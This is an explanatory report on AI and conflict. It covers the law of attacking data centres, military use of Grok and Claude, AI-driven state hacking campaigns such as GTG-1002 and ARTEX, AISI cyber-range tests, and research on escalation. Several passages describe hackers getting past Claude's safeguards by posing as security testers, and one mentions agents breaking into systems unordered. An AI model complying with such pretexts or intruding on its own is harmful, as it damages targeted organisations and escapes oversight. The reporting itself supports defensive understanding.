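The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that customary law binds them to the same basic rules. An attacker has to pass three tests:

1. The target must be a military objective. Under Article 52(2), it must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.
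2. The attack must be proportionate. The expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.
3. The attacker must take precautions, which means doing whatever is feasible to reduce that harm, such as choosing another weapon or target.

For data centres, the important words in Article 52(2) are "use", which covers what a site does now, and "purpose", which covers what it will do later.

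The targeting rules apply only in an armed conflict, and the United Nations Charter separately limits when a state may use force. A state that bombed a rival's AI laboratory in peacetime would have to justify the attack under the Charter. It would also have to follow the targeting rules, because the bombing would start an armed conflict.

### Three kinds of data centre

An enemy may not attack a data centre that hosts only banks, shops and hospitals, even if its owner also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, because the legal test concerns what happens in that particular building. According to Just Security, the prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian media described the March attack as an attempt to "identify the role" of Amazon's sites, but an attacker has to identify a site's role before attacking it. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, quoted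 in Desmarais's *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, thought the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. According to Just Security, a firm verdict is impossible without knowing what the sites were running.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers and an army uses 50 of them to choose targets. The building is a dual-use object and almost certainly a military objective, but lawyers disagree about whether damage to the other 950 servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel consider the whole building military, so in their view the attacker need not count that damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian. The attacker must also consider less destructive methods, such as a hack that cuts off only the army.

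On both views, the attacker has to consider foreseeable injury, death or damage elsewhere, for example harm to patients whose hospital loses its records. Inconvenience, such as a banking app going down for a day, does not count.

Backups also affect whether an attack is proportionate. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that backups should not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite advantage. But if the army can switch to another site within minutes, the attacker gains less, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack disproportionate.

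An attacker may not know what a data centre is running. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work between sites. Intelligence about a site could therefore be out of date within hours.

A site that trains frontier models is the hardest case, because its military value may lie in the future. Just Security argues that past training isn't enough to make the site a lawful target, because bombing it takes nothing away from an army that already has copies of the finished model. The site has to be doing military work now or have a planned military use. A laboratory with no military customers would therefore remain civilian, even if an enemy suspected that its next model would be useful in war.

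The site where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok model is closer to a military objective. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a sworn statement in an environmental lawsuit over the site's gas turbines. According to *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026), Stanley called large data facilities "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production". He also said the armed forces would suffer if xAI could not keep improving its government model.

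A country at war with the United States could quote this statement to argue that the site was a lawful target, as an arms factory is. The comparison is imperfect because a factory's shells are fairly sure to work, while a half-trained model may perform poorly or be finished only after the war ends. The advantage from destroying the site might therefore be too speculative to count as definite.

### Is data an object?

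The law protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an object, because nobody can see or touch it. A minority thought that at least some important civilian data should count. The ICRC has argued that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. States also disagree. France treats civilian data such as bank and medical records as protected, while Israel accepts only tangible things as objects.

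Servers are objects whether or not data is, so in a missile attack the dispute over data mainly affects how much harm the attacker must count. Some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data that they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the damaged zones in the Emirates. If data is an object, an attacker who can foresee such a loss has to weigh it. Otherwise, the loss counts only if it leads to physical harm. The dispute matters more when a hacker deletes a country's land registry but leaves every machine working, because the attack may not damage any object if data isn't one.

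### Military use of commercial AI

Armed forces use commercial clouds because few governments could build anything comparable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. The 2026 campaign against Iran showed how extensively these companies' technology was being used in targeting.

In the war on Iran, the Pentagon used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said it helped to pick the most important targets and the weapons to use on them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people always made the final decision to fire, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

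Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Stanley's statement also confirmed Maven's use of a version of Grok for work that included targeting. Stanley said Maven had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days, and gave Grok some of the credit. He did not explain what Grok had done, and he had reason to stress its importance because the government wanted the court to dismiss the lawsuit.

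The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's model, comes mostly from unnamed sources. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. Just before the war, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told The Jerusalem Post that Claude's role was probably more about open-source intelligence. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in an American strike that killed many children at an Iranian school.

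None of this shows that the Amazon sites in the Gulf did military work. Responsible Statecraft claims that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data, but any such work by Amazon need not have been done in the Gulf. Amazon has data centres in many countries, and American rules require cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception. A Just Security article suggests that the Gulf sites were more likely to have helped run AI than to have stored secrets, because a nearby computer responds faster, but it makes clear that this is speculation.

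### Did competition over AI cause the attacks of 2026?

A state might attack a data centre for several reasons at once. The table compares the main ones with the evidence from 2026.

| Possible motive | Evidence | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting military work | Iran, Russia and Ukraine all linked their targets to enemy forces | Plausible, but outsiders can't verify most of the claims |
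| Economic pain | The attacks interrupted banking, payments and deliveries | Strong for Iran, plausible for Russia and Ukraine |
| Retaliation | Iran and Ukraine were both responding to earlier attacks | Strong |
| Prestige | Iran hit a famous American company, and Ukraine wanted to show it could answer in kind | Plausible as a second motive |
| Slowing a rival's AI | Ukraine hit sites with supercomputers, and Iran threatened an AI campus | Weak |

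RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the Amazon sites were doing military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off foreign investors, use up its enemies' air defences and make ordinary people feel the war. A simpler explanation, from a commentary published by Georgia Tech, is that the sites were large, fragile and easy to hit. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and those that got through also struck airports and hotels.

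An AI race explains the other attacks no better. In March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, which the United States has long accused of financing Iran's missile programme. Russia hit sites in Kyiv and said that Ukrainian military intelligence used one of them. Ukraine's attack on Yandex may have set back Russian AI, but the reported aims were to disrupt military planning and retaliate for Russia's attacks.

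The best evidence that AI motivated attacks comes from the Gulf. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran justified its attacks partly by pointing to American support for the region's AI industry. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi. This suggests that Iran saw AI investment as part of the American presence it wanted to punish, but doesn't show that it hoped to slow American AI. Attacking the Gulf would be an ineffective way to do that, since American companies train most of their leading models in the United States.

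No publicly documented attack seems to have had an AI programme as its main target. Both wars had causes other than competition over AI. Amazon opened its data centres in Bahrain in 2019 and in the Emirates in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the centres would have been attractive targets even without an AI race.

Military use of AI may have made data centres more tempting targets, but that is mostly an effect of the technology rather than of competition over it. The United States used AI against Iran because it was useful in a war, and Iran is not a serious competitor in AI. Rivalry between the United States and China could still have contributed indirectly by speeding up the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

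### How competition could raise the risk

Competition encourages companies to build very large sites. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE would use 5 gigawatts of power, and its original design covered 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, costs $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. At that price per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost about $150 billion. If a few such sites held much of a country's computing power, an enemy could do far more damage with each missile than in the attacks on Amazon's ordinary cloud.

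Companies would build large data centres for commercial reasons even without military competition, because training works best when the chips are close together. Military competition makes the sites larger mainly if governments speed up construction or supply money that investors would not.

Government involvement may also make private data centres more attractive targets. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirates' national security adviser, leads the Abu Dhabi project. In the United States, the Justice Department intervened to protect the power supply of xAI's data centres. An enemy may see an attack on such a data centre as a way to hurt the government directly, although a government's stake in a building does not make it a military objective.

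Rivalry with China has also helped to bring American AI to the Gulf. The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips. The Stargate UAE data centre is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran. Even without the rivalry, cheap energy and plentiful money would draw some data centres to the region, but Chinese companies would probably own more of them.

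UNIDIR also warns that if an army relies on data centres in a neutral country, its enemy may attack them and widen the war. For example, China might be tempted to strike an American data centre in the Gulf during a war over Taiwan if it believed the site was helping American forces choose targets.

### Protecting data centres

Owners can make buildings harder to damage, but cooling units and much other equipment have to stay outside. Reuters reports that the Emirates are considering blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Iran has no bombs comparable to the heavy ones American aircraft dropped on Fordow, so a mountain should offer good protection from Iranian attacks. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

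Air defence can also protect the cooling units. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, far more than the Iranian drone it might shoot down, but 100 of them would cost only a little over 1 per cent of Stargate UAE's price. The scarcity of interceptors is a greater problem than their cost. James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes told Desmarais that oil refineries and desalination plants would usually be protected before data centres, which seems right in a desert country that depends on desalination for drinking water.

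The Emirates may also spread the campus over several places. Suppose each site has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed during a war. If the risks are independent, using five sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing everything from 10 per cent to one in 100,000, but raises the chance of losing at least one site to 41 per cent. An enemy with enough missiles could attack all five together, so the real benefit would be smaller. Dispersal also suits cloud services better than training, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly.

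Governments can lower the risk to civilians by keeping military work out of data centres that civilians also use, and the law requires them to do so where feasible. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a separate military data centre, so a North Korean hack of it did not affect civilian services. Amazon also sells the Pentagon small, self-contained data centres. An attack on a separate military site would be easier to justify, but it would harm fewer civilians. An army that separates its computing may also lose access to the best commercial chips.

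Insurance spreads the cost of an attack but doesn't prevent one. Standard property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover. If a $30 billion site had a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, the expected loss would be $300 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that. Owners might also seek compensation from the host country under one of the 2,660 international investment agreements in force, a possibility that Leeds Beckett University (2026) examines. Such claims can take years.

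These costs have not stopped construction. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, according to the Middle East Institute. It argues that Iran failed to frighten investors away. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors expected that the Emirates would look for some sites abroad and that businesses would keep more of their data in Europe.

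## How has AI changed hacking by states?

AI lets state hackers attack more organisations at once and work faster after they break in. It has had less effect on how they break in, since the documented attacks of 2026 mostly relied on familiar weaknesses and stolen credentials. Tests suggest that the newest models could do more, at least on an unmonitored network. Attacks that use AI rose sharply in autumn 2026, but public data do not show that AI has made state hacking as a whole more frequent or more harmful.

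### The stages of an attack

A cyber operation uses computer intrusion to spy on, disrupt or destroy an opponent's systems. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The table groups these stages into four and adds the choice of target.

| Stage | What happens | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Officials decide whom to attack and why | Little, because people still decide |
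| Reconnaissance | Hackers look for exposed systems and weaknesses | Software can examine many organisations at once |
| Entry | Hackers get in through a flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee | Models help to find flaws and write convincing messages |
| Expansion | Hackers gain more privileges and reach other machines | Software picks the next step and tries another if it fails |
| Objective | Hackers copy, change or destroy data | Copying and sorting take less time |

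Much of the gain comes from AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Kaspersky found at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The Chinese-speaking hackers, whom Kaspersky did not link to any known group, broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an agent, it examined the first machine within two minutes and mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, spreading to other machines and copying a database took less than an hour.

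### What the models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It works out the longest task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle 16-minute tasks. A year later, models would be able to handle 45-minute tasks at the slower rate and tasks of just over an hour and a half at the faster one.

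Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure by how much, because the models completed nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a model completed every step for the first time in April 2026. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

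| Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
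| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security software, but no people or AI responding to alerts. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

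A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy test network cost a median of $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the test network may be more secure than many real ones.

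Results were more mixed in another test, by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model succeeded in every simple network attack, but in only 52 per cent of tasks that required avoiding detection, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI nevertheless places GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The three organisations probably mean different things by "hardened", so their results need not conflict.

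### Why small gains in reliability matter

If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the attack 19 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate for each step to 98 per cent increases the completion rate to 52 per cent.

The last column of the table adds a 5 per cent chance at each step that defenders notice the attack and stop it, a possibility that AISI's ranges leave out.

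| Reliability per step | Success with no defenders | Success with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 19% | 4% |
| 98% | 52% | 10% |
| 99% | 72% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 19% |

Even a model that never made a mistake would fail about four times in five against these defenders. But a hacker who attacked 200 organisations with a 10 per cent chance of success at each would still expect to break into about 20.

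The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and the second in six. In this calculation, that means reliability per step rose from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. Some of the difference may be luck, because AISI ran each version only ten times. Real steps also vary in difficulty. If every step had a 96.3 per cent chance of success, a model would complete about 18 steps on average, but the first version averaged 22, so its failures probably came mostly at hard steps late in the attack.

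### From LameHug to GTG-1002

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malicious software from the Russian state group APT28 that used a language model to turn plain instructions into commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) reports that a researcher at MITRE, an American research organisation, called it "fairly primitive" and probably a trial, because people had scripted all the important decisions.

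Four months later Anthropic reported a much more ambitious operation. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

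If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because only a few of the intrusions succeeded and the hackers had to check Claude's results. These sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as secret.

Some outside experts doubted the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other companies to look for, and said the hackers had used ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that hackers could get so much more out of a model than everyone else does. Anthropic sells AI to defenders, so it had an interest in the story, although the story also drew attention to a failure of its own safeguards. China denied involvement.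 Other companies have since reported similar methods, which makes the basic account more believable, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

### The Chinese-linked campaigns of October 2026

The best-documented cases of 2026 involve ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's security with AI agents. It has no model of its own, so users connect one from an outside company. The FBI found that hackers mostly chose Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, because they were capable and cheap and did not refuse requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The developer withdrew the program in October after widespread abuse, but copies still circulate.

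Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to attack the American company ConnectWise, which backs up other companies' cloud data. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, reports that the group tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers and in some cases gained privileged access within three hours. China's embassy in Washington responded that China "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law" and objected to "smears".

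The figure of 2,250 counts attempts rather than successes. The security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 customers, and more than 300 of those sign-ins succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The hackers also made more than 151,000 automated password guesses, all of which failed. They got in with credentials stolen from ConnectWise, which were the most important part of the campaign. AI certainly made the campaign faster, but it is unclear how the hackers obtained the credentials or whether AI helped them do so.

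A second group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and chip firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140, though it was only moderately confident about some of these intrusions.

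Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typing commands by hand would enter up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He nevertheless described the campaign as a faster and larger version of existing attacks, which organisations could still detect if they watched their networks around the clock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. A human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at important points. Rohit Nambiar, a Google threat analyst quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, said there was no evidence yet of hackers leaving an entire attack to AI. (Agents that broke into systems without anyone's orders are a separate problem.)

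Many other cases have no confirmed link to a state. CrowdStrike thought a person in China acting alone had probably carried out the ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial firms. The American cyber security agency CISA said in November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools, some of them at federal agencies. It did not give a number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Britain's prime minister said AI seemed to have helped an attack that month on the country's welfare ministry, but the government has not named a culprit.

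The record also covers Chinese hacking more heavily because much of it comes from American companies. They have customers to protect from Chinese hackers and little reason to publish what American agencies do with AI. Their silence about those agencies is therefore weak evidence that the United States uses AI less than China does.

### Espionage against AI developers

Competition over AI has given states new targets for theft. Stolen chip designs can save years of research, and a leading model's weights would give a thief the finished system. In the clearest public case, the thief was an employee rather than a hacker. An American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers while setting up a company in China.

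Weights are harder to copy out because of their size. A model with a trillion learned numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes less than a day, but if the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it would take about three months, and someone would have a good chance of noticing in that time.

A rival can avoid this problem by copying a model through distillation. It asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not show that the Chinese government had ordered the copying.

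DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge from OpenAI in 2025, when it said that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its training data came from the web and could include text written by AI. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a partisan article, reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks could come from deliberate copying or from AI-written text that others had posted online, and they would not show that anyone had stolen the weights.

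Hackers also steal access to models. Amazon found a campaign that used stolen account keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Amazon linked this and other ARTEX activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups connected with China. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that another of the campaigns targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, so some of these groups may simply have wanted money.

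China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the American National Security Agency had hacked the centre that keeps China's official time. The United States did not address the charge directly and called China the most active cyber threat to American networks.

Export controls on chips make copying AI more valuable to China, because copying reduces the computing power needed to catch up, although companies would try to copy each other's AI even if their governments were on good terms. Vapor Panda's new interest in chip firms fits this motive but does not prove it, since the group also attacked drug companies and banks, and nobody has said publicly what it took from the chip firms.

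### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI agents help attackers by doing work that used to require scarce, skilled people. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that good hackers once concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents can now examine every forgotten website and old program that an organisation owns. Roth, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), adds that a warning may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system still takes an hour.

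But current tools send bursts of requests that defenders can spot, and Ireland's cyber security agency expects them to fall for decoys because they work quickly rather than stealthily. This matters less to a thief, who can take the data and leave, than to a government that wants to read another's messages for years. Irregular's results on avoiding detection suggest that this is still a problem with newer models.

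AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. AISI reports that when it had several recent models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own software, and they can search it before release. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If so, holding back one company's model achieved little.

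Restricting a model's release can only delay wider access to similar hacking abilities. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's monitoring, are four to six months behind the best models, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

How much those months help defenders depends on how quickly people install updates. Suppose defenders find and fix a flaw five months before attackers could find it, and each month half of the still-vulnerable computers receive the update. By the time attackers can find the flaw, only about 3 per cent of the computers are still vulnerable, compared with half if the lead had been one month.

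An update can also show attackers where the flaw was. CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of intrusions using publicly disclosed flaws came within 48 hours of disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026). At the rate in the example, less than 5 per cent of computers would have the update by then.

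The balance therefore probably differs between organisations. A cloud company that updates its machines automatically may gain more from AI than its attackers do. A water company with 20-year-old equipment gains little from learning about flaws that it can't fix, and states that want to disrupt a rival's infrastructure can choose targets like this one.

Booz Allen instead recommends that the United States build "cyber overmatch", with faster AI for both attack and defence. The firm sells such services to the American government. Its advice could contribute to a security dilemma, because China can't tell whether an American hacking agent is meant for defence. Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software is less provocative, since it protects Chinese users too.

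### Has state hacking increased?

Britain publishes some of the most detailed figures, and they don't show a steady rise. The NCSC's reporting years end on 31 August.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of cyberattacks | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's help | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

The earlier figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), which also gives 89 nationally significant incidents for 2023–24. The later ones come from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The figures include attacks by criminals as well as states. Serious incidents more than doubled in one year, then fell by about 60 per cent the next, while AI models kept improving.

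That fall is hard to reconcile with what the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in April 2026. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), he said that Britain was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate, the total would have passed 80 after 20 weeks. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, but the reason for the difference isn't clear from the published figures.

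There is better evidence that states account for much of the threat. Horne said in April that foreign governments were behind most of the serious incidents. In a later lecture, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, he said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75 per cent were linked to states. He did not say how many had involved AI.

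The British year also ended just before the wave of ARTEX attacks. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. A rise that fast probably reflects both more attacks and more people looking for them. Criminals also use the same tools, and the counts don't show how many of these attacks states would have carried out anyway by older methods.

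Some of the acceleration began without frontier AI. CrowdStrike recorded a 42 per cent increase between 2024 and 2025 in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. It says that this trend and the faster use of disclosed flaws started before frontier models were used to search for vulnerabilities. War and political tension also give governments more reasons to hack.

AI has so far had a clearer effect on the number of targets than on the severity of the damage. Most of the known ARTEX campaigns stole information or access, although some attacks also disabled services. NotPetya, the costliest state cyberattack on record, used no modern AI. The Russian software spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, so any increase in damage will depend largely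 on whether governments choose to cause it.

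## Do cyberattacks lead to armed conflict or nuclear crises?

No publicly known cyberattack has started a war. The victims of state hacking have mostly responded with sanctions, diplomatic expulsions, criminal charges or hacking of their own. Intrusions into nuclear command systems are more dangerous, because the victim may mistake spying for the start of an attempt to disarm it. AI could make both kinds of intrusion more common, and an AI agent may also break into a foreign system without being ordered to.

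### Twenty years of state hacking

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset records cyber operations between pairs of rival states. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) describes its latest version, which covers 2000 to 2020. It contains 433 incidents, according to *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, an article by the same team for the Modern War Institute. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of them and simple disruption, such as knocking a website offline, 28 per cent. Only about 11 per cent did more serious damage to the victim's systems.

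The team also rated each incident's severity from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (mass deaths). A few incidents reached 5 or 6, and none went higher. Victims made concessions in only 2.8 per cent of cases, or about 12. An earlier version with 266 incidents also had about 12 concessions (4.5 per cent), so adding 167 incidents added almost none. A government that suffers a cyberattack therefore rarely has to choose between giving in and fighting.

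Albania responded unusually strongly to destructive Iranian cyberattacks in 2022. It considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but instead expelled Iran's diplomats. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

The dataset relies on public reports, so it misses operations that stayed secret. It also contains no attack that killed many people, so it can't show how a government would respond to one.

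### Cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

Hacking might also make an existing war worse. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) tested this using reports of 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events in the war in eastern Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. It measured whether fighting rose or fell in the days after a burst of cyberattacks by one side, allowing for elections, holidays and ceasefires.

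Each side's physical attacks clearly provoked the other's. When rebel attacks rose, government attacks also rose, peaking about two days later. Changes in government violence explained about 12 per cent of the later variation in rebel violence, and rebel violence explained 7 per cent of the variation in government violence. Cyberattacks explained 2 per cent at most. The two sides' hackers did not seem to respond to each other either. Kostyuk and Zhukov found a similar lack of connection between cyberattacks and violence in Syria, using data on 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence.

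Most of these cyberattacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic. Some experts whom Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed also suspected that Russia had held back from more aggressive hacking to protect its access to Ukrainian networks, which it used for spying. But Russia had much less reason to hold back after it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and Bateman concludes that its cyberattacks did negligible damage after the opening phase.

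Riedel and Runge find correlations between cyberattacks on states and physical conflict. Their analysis is exploratory, and political tension could explain the correlations by increasing both.

### Would the public want to retaliate?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to an attack on its infrastructure. Each person read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and the consequences also varied. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent supported retaliating with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after an airstrike and 62 per cent after a nuclear attack, according to their summary in Good Authority.

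A presentation by Schneider (2018), apparently on the same survey, lists nine scenarios. If the respondents were spread evenly, only about 120 people read each scenario, so chance could just about explain the gap between 42 and 55 per cent, but is less likely to explain the gap between 42 and 62 per cent.

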